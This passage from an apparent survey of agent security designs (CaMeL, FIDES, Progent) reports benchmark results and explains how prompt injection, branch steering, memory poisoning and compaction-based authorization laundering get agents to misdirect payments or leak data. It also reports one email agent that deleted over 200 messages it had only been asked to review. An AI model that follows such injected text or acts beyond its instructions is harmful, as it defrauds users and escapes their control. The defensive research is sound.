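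The reruns also help separate the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies. In 97 of the banking suite's 144 cases, the attack needs a tool call or file that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, so the fixed plan should stop about two-thirds of the attacks by itself. In the other 47, the attacker could in principle succeed through the user's own plan, as with the plumber's transfer. Yet with policies off, attacks on those cases succeeded in only three of 141 runs with MiMo-v2.5 and in none with GPT-5.2. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

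In those results, the policies stop only a handful of attacks and reduce the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The results probably understate the policies' value, because AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would stop trying to give the agent new orders and instead try to make the quarantined model misreport an account number, which only a policy can catch. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has yet given this class of defence the systematic adaptive testing that model-level defences have had.

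AgentDojo also has few tasks that require an agent to change its plan after reading something. *DRIFT* (2025) identified six, and CaMeL completed none of them, so the 77% is a poor guide to how CaMeL would do on such tasks.

### False values inside a correct plan

The closest thing to an attack tailored to CaMeL comes from work on agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might be there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model reports what each screenshot shows, and the program picks the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

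An attacker can influence which of these branches the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported a cookie notice, the program followed its branch for dismissing one, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website. Control-flow integrity held throughout because every step was in the plan.

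They tried two defences, one that checked the screenshot against the page's underlying code and one that asked other models for a second opinion. Attacks got past both, and the second also interfered with legitimate work when they made it strict enough to catch more attacks. They had left out CaMeL's policies because a click can dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the cursor, whereas a call to a transfer tool always moves money.

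Utility also fell. The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is the share of 109 tasks that the CaMeL version of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent completed at least once in five attempts. The tasks were evidently those the ordinary agent could do. On a single attempt, the CaMeL version completed 28%. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, a smaller increase than on AgentDojo.

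A follow-up, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), restores some of the protection the policies provided. Its system, COBRA, assigns each branch a set of permitted destinations and tools before the agent looks at the screen, so a fake cookie notice shouldn't be able to send the agent to an unapproved site. If the task depends on a security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA prompts the user for it while writing the plan. This is better than prompting at payment time, when the attacker's version of the value may already be on screen.

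### Harm through text alone

CaMeL controls an agent's actions. Its design explicitly excludes harm done purely through text, so it is not meant to prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

Such a summary can still cost the user money. Suppose the intruder in the plumber's mailbox writes that the plumber has changed banks and gives a new account number. The user asks for a summary of the week's email, reads about the change and updates the saved payee by hand, which moves the false number from an untrusted source to a trusted one. The next time the agent pays the plumber, it takes the account number from the trusted list, and the policy allows the transfer to the intruder.

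Willison had warned of a similar attack in 2023, in which a hijacked quarantined model could encode the user's private data as a meaningless-looking string and tell the user to paste it into a website. He thought a model that warned users about such messages might be worthwhile, because a false alarm would do little harm.

Text that contains an image or link can also leak data without any action by the user, as in ForcedLeak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that once an agent has read untrusted input, its output shouldn't carry this kind of risk. A system built on CaMeL would therefore need a policy for what it displays, as well as for its more obvious tools.

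### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a system's behaviour, without sending it directly. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels against their own system. The first exploits indirect dependence. If a program takes a visible step only when a private value is high, anyone who sees the step learns something about the value. In the second, the attacker causes an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about the data. The designers also discussed timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

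Garby and colleagues found related gaps in how the interpreter assigns tags. If a branch depends on a secret and changes a variable, CaMeL tags the variable as secret. If the program skips that branch, the variable keeps its old tag, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much. The loop that retries failed programs has another gap because it runs outside the interpreter. Each failure can leak one bit (a yes or no) about a secret, and repeated retries could in principle leak all of it.

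For most users, these leaks matter less than a false account number, because they occur only in programs with a certain structure, and the attacker doesn't write the program. A third gap seems more serious for payments. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter can treat it as trusted, which could let an altered account number pass a policy meant to stop it. Gaps like these look fixable, because Garby and colleagues built an interpreter for their own small language and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. However, CaMeL's programs are in Python, which models know far better than that language.

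### Several agents working together

Companies increasingly divide work among agents, with an orchestrator agent handing tasks to specialists. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL.

One experiment used an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's program included the summary in its request to the notification agent, and the summary still contained the instruction. Because the notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, its planning model treated the injected instruction as part of a trusted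 request and wrote a program that also sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if a system like this has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass one tool's results to another, some user request will put untrusted data into an agent's instructions.

The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message, which contains instructions, but never sees the data in the variables. For example, to pass on feedback for a colleague named Dora, the orchestrator sends a message telling the Slack agent to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient. The feedback is in a variable, which the Slack agent's program fetches while running. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a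 tool's output, and each variable keeps its tags when it moves to another agent.

The main test ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, with AgentDojo's tools divided among specialist agents under an orchestrator. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

Nearly all of that improvement came from ordinary CaMeL, and most of it was on two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more of the 4,745 attacks, although those extra attacks had all succeeded through boundary laundering. The applicant example is better evidence that Multi-CaMeL is necessary, because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit the boundary between agents.

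On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

Some failures occurred because the plan couldn't adapt to an unexpected answer. In several cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The orchestrator had already written the full program, which continued as if the data were for the requested dates.

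Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies, so the results cover only control-flow integrity, and a false value could still pass from one agent to the next. The proof of multi-CaMeL's guarantee also assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from one parent, so it doesn't cover agents that share a memory or message each other freely. Multi-CaMeL extends the original interpreter and so has the same gap with skipped branches, but it avoids the leak from retries because it doesn't retry failed programs.

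### CaMeL's influence on Chrome

Google has used part of the idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a model called the User Alignment Critic, "inspired partially" by the two-model pattern and CaMeL. It checks each action that Chrome's agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't pass text to it directly. Google describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

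This arrangement is almost the reverse of CaMeL's. Chrome's planning model reads web pages, which Parker acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. The isolated model only checks the planner's proposals. Because that check is a model's judgement, Chrome doesn't have control-flow integrity in CaMeL's sense. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and can propose something else, so a hijacked planner has more than one chance.

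Chrome adds some firmer rules. Ordinary software restricts the web addresses the model generates to known public ones, so they can't carry private data out. The agent also asks before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and is meant to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. Google doesn't explain why it didn't adopt CaMeL's fixed plans. A possible reason, given the 28% that Foerster and colleagues measured on a single attempt, is that a browser agent that had to plan its whole route before seeing a page would fail at much of what people want it to do.

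## FIDES: labelling what the agent reads and remembers

CaMeL's planning model writes its whole program before the agent opens any email, so it does badly when the next step depends on what an email contains. FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Ordinary software tracks which data could have influenced each choice and blocks actions that untrusted data could have caused. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds FIDES on a method that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

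### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether its source is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label records whether the data is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The labels have an order:

$$T \sqsubseteq U, \qquad L \sqsubseteq H$$

The order determines which way data may move. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may, and public data may go wherever secret data may, but not the reverse.

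A result that draws on two items, *x* and *y*, gets the stricter label of each kind:

$$\ell(\text{result}) = \ell(x) \sqcup \ell(y)$$

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Suppose an agent writes a message using the user's bank balance, which is trusted and secret, and a web page, which is untrusted and public. The message's label is

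$$(T, H) \sqcup (U, L) = (U, H)$$

An attacker could have influenced the message, and it could reveal the balance, so the agent shouldn't send it to just anyone.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read an item. The join is then the overlap between the lists, since a text based on two documents should go only to people who may read both. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the software won't let it reply to Marco without asking. The label therefore protects against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

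FIDES labels a model's answers conservatively. It is hard to tell which parts of its context the model used for an answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of the whole context.

### One tool call at a time

As under Biba's integrity rule, an agent that only tracked labels could no longer pay the plumber once it had opened the plumber's email. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

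When a tool returns a result, software labels each field and compares that label with the context's. If adding the field wouldn't make the context's label stricter, the planning model sees it. Otherwise, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model might see the dates and amounts but not the descriptions, which strangers can write.

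The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If it needs information about them, it can query a quarantined model, as in CaMeL, and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software prevents any other output and stores the answer in a new variable. The planning model can open that variable, but doing so adds the variable's label to the context.

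FIDES also records the type of each answer, because some types can carry more information than others:

$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

A policy can then exempt yes-or-no answers, as Willison's design did for fixed categories. But the attacker may still control the answer. If the agent checks whether an email requests a meeting, a false "yes" could put an unwanted meeting in the user's calendar.

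Before each tool call, the software checks the label on the choice of tool and the label on each argument against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The other allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it is on the data's list of permitted readers.

### The invoice under FIDES

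To pay the plumber, the planning model first searches the mailbox. The software stores the text of the email in a variable, so the planning model never reads the hidden paragraph about the €5,000 transfer. The planning model then queries the quarantined model for the amount due and the account number, receives them as two more variables, and requests a transfer using both.

The planning model chose the transfer tool in a trusted context, but both arguments came from the email. What happens next depends on the policy:

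- If every argument must be trusted, the software blocks the transfer, even when the invoice is genuine.
- If only the account number must be trusted, the planning model has to take it from the user's saved payees, and an attacker can at most inflate the amount.
- If only the choice of tool must be trusted, the transfer goes ahead, and an attacker who changed the account number gets paid.

The middle policy suits the invoice best, and FIDES supports it. In their AgentDojo tests, however, Costa and colleagues used the loosest of the three policies for sending money. That policy would stop an email from starting a transfer but not from supplying a false account number for one the user had requested.

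### Results on AgentDojo

The FIDES paper tests security with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a standard AgentDojo attack that names the tools the attacker wants the agent to use. Excluding cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, about the same as the 20 for a much simpler defence that removes unneeded tools at the start. With policy checks on, none succeeded.

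No attack succeeded against an ordinary agent with label checks either, so the reason to add FIDES's variables and quarantined model is that they let the agent complete more tasks under the same checks. The table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs.

| Model and design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
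| GPT-4o, label checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, label checks only | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged across the four environments, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than label checks alone. With o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables better, the gain was about 16 points. However, FIDES with o1 completed about 23 points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3 points, measured with the policy checks off.

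FIDES is meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as the banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls.

Hiding data can also lead the planning model to guess. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. The model saw a large payment and changed the password without looking at the payment's description. This broke no policy, and the task counted as a success.

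The test gave FIDES an important advantage. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that some AgentDojo attack used, so the labels were correct by construction. A company deploying an agent doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be. They also left out the restricted answer types because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the test didn't measure how safe the exception for yes-or-no answers is. Like CaMeL's main results, the FIDES results came from a fixed set of attacks that predated the design.

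Even with correct labels, FIDES blocks only direct flows of data, so it leaves open side channels like those in CaMeL. Labels also don't ensure that the agent's conclusions are sound. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reviewing a scientific paper that calls itself the best work in its field. The praise contains no instruction and causes no forbidden action, but it can still raise the paper's score.

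### From research to products

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how it works for an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report instructing the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but its context then counts as private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data.

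Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support to GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. The support covers selected tools from GitHub's MCP server, which can now attach labels to its results. Developers have to turn both features on.

### Who assigns the first label

All of this depends on the first label being right. Narisetty and colleagues argue that deployments will fail at assigning this label, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to do it.

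An email can come from a confirmed address and still contain text that shouldn't be trusted. A mail server can often confirm which domain a message came from, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could trust the sender's address on that basis. But the intruder in the plumber's mailbox sends from the plumber's real address, so a developer who also trusted the text of messages from confirmed contacts would label the intruder's paragraph as trusted.

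Labels based on where data is stored can also be wrong. GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted, and those from private repositories as trusted. This is a sensible default for code, but a private store can hold text from strangers. In ForcedLeak, the attacker's text was in the company's own CRM, so a similar rule would have marked it as trusted.

Developers will also forget some labels. Agent Framework's first version of FIDES treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's later documentation gives a safer default, which treats such output as untrusted but still public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, nothing marks the salaries as private. Individual items without a label still count as trusted and public.

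Text that the user pastes in is a problem here too, because FIDES normally labels the user's messages as trusted.

Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted if a prompt-injection detector finds no problem. That would let the agent do more, but attackers could then get a trusted label by fooling the detector. Nasr and colleagues' attacks routinely fooled such detectors.

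### How labels spread

Even correct labels can spread until the agent is allowed to do very little, because labels only get stricter under the joining rule. Microsoft lists this among FIDES's limitations: once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report.

The label-checks-only rows in the table show how much this can lower task completion. On Slack, where many tasks begin by reading other people's messages, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Variables help as long as the planning model doesn't need to open them, but 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks require it to see a tool's result before it can choose the next step.

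If the planning model were given the labels and policies, it could avoid opening data that would block a later step. Costa and colleagues suggest this, but FIDES doesn't do it yet. Developers can also have the software prompt the user to approve a blocked action.

### Notes that lose their source

Many agents keep notes between sessions, which makes labels harder to preserve. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, anything a tool writes also gets a label, so a note saved from an untrusted email should stay untrusted. But many memory systems use a language model to extract facts, rewrite them and merge them with older notes. Unless the software carries the labels through each of these steps, a stranger's claim can end up looking like a trusted fact about the user.

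*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email with a false claim that the user wants a copy of every outgoing invoice sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that believed the email might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory could save the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

To measure this, they joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of separate sessions that shared one memory. They added the attacker's text to a single tool result and counted how often the agent pursued the attacker's goal in later sessions. In those sessions, the text could reach the agent only through memory. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Refining the attack for a particular memory system raised its success by roughly 2% to 31%.

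Sometimes the text survived because the original note stayed in memory and the agent retrieved it again. In other cases, the agent acted on the note and then saved a record of what it had done, which created a new note with the same false instruction. Deleting the original note might therefore not remove the instruction.

Commercial assistants save false memories readily. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attackers planted the memory they wanted in 24 of 25 cases on each of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the attack to work, the assistant must also retrieve the memory and act on it. When the user's later request was close to the attacker's goal, attacks aimed at an action succeeded from start to finish between 3% and 66% of the time. When the request was unrelated, they succeeded at most 5% of the time. An attacker therefore does best with a false memory about something the user often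 asks for, such as paying bills.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice. When the agent condenses its notes, the malicious wording and the name of the source may disappear while the detail that triggers the action survives, so a filter that searches the notes for suspicious instructions would find nothing.

The obvious remedy is to apply the joining rule to memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that software record each item's origin based on the channel it arrived on, never on its content. A summary gets the lowest trust level among its sources, even if the new wording looks harmless. An untrusted note can lead to a consequential action only if several independent trusted parties vouch for the note or the user authorises that specific action.

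This seems right, but it brings back the problem of labels spreading, now over a much longer period. A profile that merges the user's stated preferences with facts from hundreds of emails would be untrusted as a whole, and the agent would have to keep asking about preferences it was supposed to remember. Keeping the user's own statements in separate notes would avoid much of this, though it would make the memory less convenient.

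### Summaries that speak for the user

Labels can also get lost within a single session, through context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation gets too long, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. According to *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting during a compaction in February 2026, and then deleted more than 200 messages that it had only been asked to review.

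That was an accident, but Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied how an attacker could exploit the same process. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary into the conversation as a user message, although a model had written it.

This can defeat a defence that works out what the agent may do from the user's request. The tests mainly used Progent, which uses a model to turn the request into a policy. In one example, the user asks how much they spent in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest message and writes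 a policy that allows one transfer, to the attacker.

A comparison showed that the summary's position was responsible. Of the new policies, 16 of 30 named the attacker's account when the summary was in the user's position, compared with none of 28 when the team presented the summaries as tool results.

Newer models recognised injected instructions when writing summaries. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They did much worse when the attacker supplied only false data. In the clearest test, the user gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number and contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

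Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. When GPT-5.5 wrote the policies instead of GPT-4o, the rate was still 59%. Policies based on the user's words never allowed the payment. An agent acting under the summary-based policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

A better summariser can't fully solve this. Let *p_L* be the probability that a check accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p_A* the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that if the check sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it, then

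$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much texts containing legitimate records differ from texts containing forged ones. If the attacker copies a real notice so well that the difference is 0, the check must accept the forgery as often as the real notice. This is close to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about claims an agent can't verify.

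Progent's standard integrations write one policy at the start of a session, and a later summary can't change that policy. Fei and colleagues tested a modified version that writes a new policy for each request. They made the change because the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a single policy, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. A developer who wanted an agent to handle several requests in one session would probably do the same.

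The proposed solution is to let the agent keep reading the summary but give the policy writer only the user's own messages. The software marks these messages with a cryptographic code when they arrive and carries them over word for word. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows nothing.

In 40 attacked sessions, seven attacks succeeded without this protection and none with it, as long as the agent worked from the summary. Relabelling the summary as a tool result also stopped every attack in those sessions. But with relabelling, the policy writer receives only the user's latest message. In the rent test, that message didn't include the recipient, and the resulting policies allowed payment to anyone.

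The protection has only run on replayed test sessions, and it still treats pasted text as the user's words. OpenAI has made a similar but simpler change. Since 15 October 2026, the model that reviews Codex's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words.

Fei and colleagues didn't test FIDES. Its joining rule should give a summary the strictest label of anything that went into it, and data that stays hidden in variables wouldn't reach the summary. But Microsoft is considering relaxing labels after compaction, to stop them from spreading through the rest of a session. If the attacker's account number is still in the summary, as it usually was in the rent test, relaxing the label would mark it as trusted.

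## Progent: checking every tool call against a policy

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent by tracking data as it moves through the agent, so developers have to rebuild how the agent plans or label everything it reads. Progent requires neither. It keeps a list of the tool calls that the current task needs, and ordinary software checks each call against the list before the call takes effect. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) presents this as a way to enforce least privilege over arguments as well as tools. For example, a rule about the recipient can block the transfer to the thief while still letting the agent use the same tool to pay the plumber.

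A company can run Progent as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent's code. The proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent itself, so the developer has to add a few lines of code for those.

### The invoice as a list of rules

Each rule names a tool and either allows or forbids it. It can also set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, up to €600. Once the agent has looked up the plumber among the saved payees, the policy might be, in simplified notation:

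```
allow search_mailbox  when sender = "plumber"
allow read_email      when sender = "plumber"
allow transfer        when to = "plumber's saved account" and amount <= 600
```

The agent opens the invoice, reads the hidden paragraph and falls for it. It requests the thief's transfer first and the plumber's second:

```
transfer(to = "thief's account", amount = 5000)            blocked
transfer(to = "plumber's saved account", amount = 480)     allowed
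```

Progent checks any forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks a call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. Shi and colleagues tested it with an error message that tells the agent to carry on with the user's task, so the agent can still pay the plumber. The check doesn't use a model, so the wording of the hidden paragraph can't affect it.

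### Who writes the policy

Few users would write rules for every task, so a language model drafts the policy. It writes the first draft using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a stranger's email can't influence that draft. But a request rarely contains details like the plumber's account number, and the agent may discover partway through that it needs another tool. Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy during the task.

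After each tool call, the model decides whether the result could matter to the policy, without seeing the result. If it could, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker's text can then reach the model that is writing the policy. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) criticise Progent for this in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper mostly from NVIDIA.

The current version of Progent limits the damage with a second check. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. An SMT solver, a program that can settle whether a logical formula always holds, tests whether the proposed policy *P*′ satisfies

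$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval.

In the invoice case, the first policy might allow transfers of up to €600 to any account, and the payee lookup would narrow that to the plumber's account. If the hidden paragraph later leads the model to add the thief's account to the policy, the solver reports an expansion.

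But if the agent opens the email before it looks up the payee, the attacker can try to get the policy narrowed from "any account" to their own. The new policy allows fewer calls, so the solver accepts it and Progent applies it without asking anyone. The solver only compares the new policy with the old one, which already allowed the theft.

A developer can close this gap with a fixed rule, which Progent calls a generic policy. For example, a rule that forbids transfers to anyone outside the saved payees would override whatever the model writes. Someone has to think of the rule in advance, but one rule about payees would cover every bill the user asks the agent to pay.

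### The first results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and utility stayed about the same. On Agent Security Bench, another test suite with ten kinds of agent, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used attack tools with names and descriptions very close to those of tools the task needed. Handwritten rules brought the rate to zero.

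In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to imitate a careless user, which makes the 1.0% more impressive in one respect, but monotonic confinement contributed nothing to it. The 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies, including after it had read the attacker's text.

With policy updates turned off, so that only the first policy applied, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. Most of the protection therefore came from a policy written before the agent had read anything. When a security-minded person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

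That review might not take much effort, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions. But very few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a person supervising more open-ended work would probably see many more requests and read them less carefully.

Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, again with every expansion approved. The first inserted text telling the policy writer to allow all tools. The second added a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, a program that searches for effective injections. They report only marginal increases in attack success, and Narisetty and colleagues put the resulting rates at roughly 0.5 to 4.2%.

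A model that chooses the policy can still be a weak point. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested model-selected policies in a different system. Adaptive attackers breached them in about 10% of AgentDojo's banking scenarios but never in the other three environments.

### The LaunchSafe re-test

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues reported an independent test of Progent on a much weaker agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own agent-security tools that also rely on checks outside the model, and so has a commercial interest in the approach working.

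They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, as both the agent and the policy writer, and let policy updates add permissions. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace environments with every attacker goal. They left out the travel environment because the model kept getting stuck in long loops. They repeated the study three times, with one attempt per case in each run.

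Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template. It described the malicious action as harmless, already authorised and required by the task, to try to get the policy writer to add it to the list. The table gives averages over the three runs. Both utility columns come from runs with the standard attack.

| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent |
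|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging, given how well adaptive attacks worked against the twelve model-level defences and detectors. But the difference between the success rates, 4.2% for the standard attack and 2.6% for the adaptive one, rests on very few events. The rates imply about 17 and 13 successes, out of 480 attempts each.

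Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant to fool the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. The low rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They didn't test optimised attacks, or attacks that use only calls the policy already allows. They plan to study the second kind next, and it seems more important, since a deterministic check won't block a call that the policy allows.

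The workspace results lower all three average attack rates. No injection succeeded against the small model there, even with no defence, apparently because most of those tasks only involve reading and summarising. On banking and Slack alone, the averages are 38.7% without Progent, 6.4% with it and 4.0% under the adaptive attack.

Progent's drawback is also clearest in Workspace, where it halved utility even though it had no attacks to stop. Across the three environments, utility fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, to write the policy and reconsider it after tool calls. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of utility with GPT-4o, so the loss here is probably partly due to a small model struggling to write good policies. Companies that run Progent on a small model to save money can expect the same difficulty.

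### Tasks that need more tools

A better policy writer doesn't remove the problem entirely. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks in which they must adjust their plans along the way. The agent has about 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and a task takes about seven steps. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but utility without an attack fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility fell from 51.7% to 25.0%.

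The policy writer struggled to predict which of the many tools a task would need. Its mistakes accumulated over the longer tasks until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model, so Progent's revisable policies have some value. Still, nobody would deploy an agent that completes 7% of its tasks, and good policies probably don't fully explain its low attack success rate.

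### Where an argument came from

Progent compares the values in a tool call with the policy, but it doesn't record where the values came from. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in a file, the policy has to allow a number that the agent will read from that file. The rule can't distinguish the genuine number from one that a thief has substituted.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) criticises Progent on this point with an example. In some tasks, the user wants to email Lily White. In another, the user wants to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells the agent to email Lily. A list of allowed recipients that includes her address permits the attack, and one that omits it blocks the legitimate emails. On recorded runs that included such cases, Progent stopped 97.7% of the attacks but allowed only 69.2% of the legitimate runs.

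That comparison is unfair to Progent as Shi and colleagues designed it, because the test used one policy per agent for all tasks. A policy written for the calendar task would not need to allow email. The criticism does apply within a single task, as in the bill example, where the user has asked for the same kind of call that the thief wants.

One remedy is to add provenance to the check. *LivePI* (2026) describes a gate that applies fixed rules to the tool, its arguments, and whether the session has already read untrusted data. Agent-Sentry traces the source of each argument and sends the cases it can't settle to a model. In its own tests, it allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and stopped 96.8% of attacks, but on recorded runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it allowed only 64.4% of the legitimate ones.

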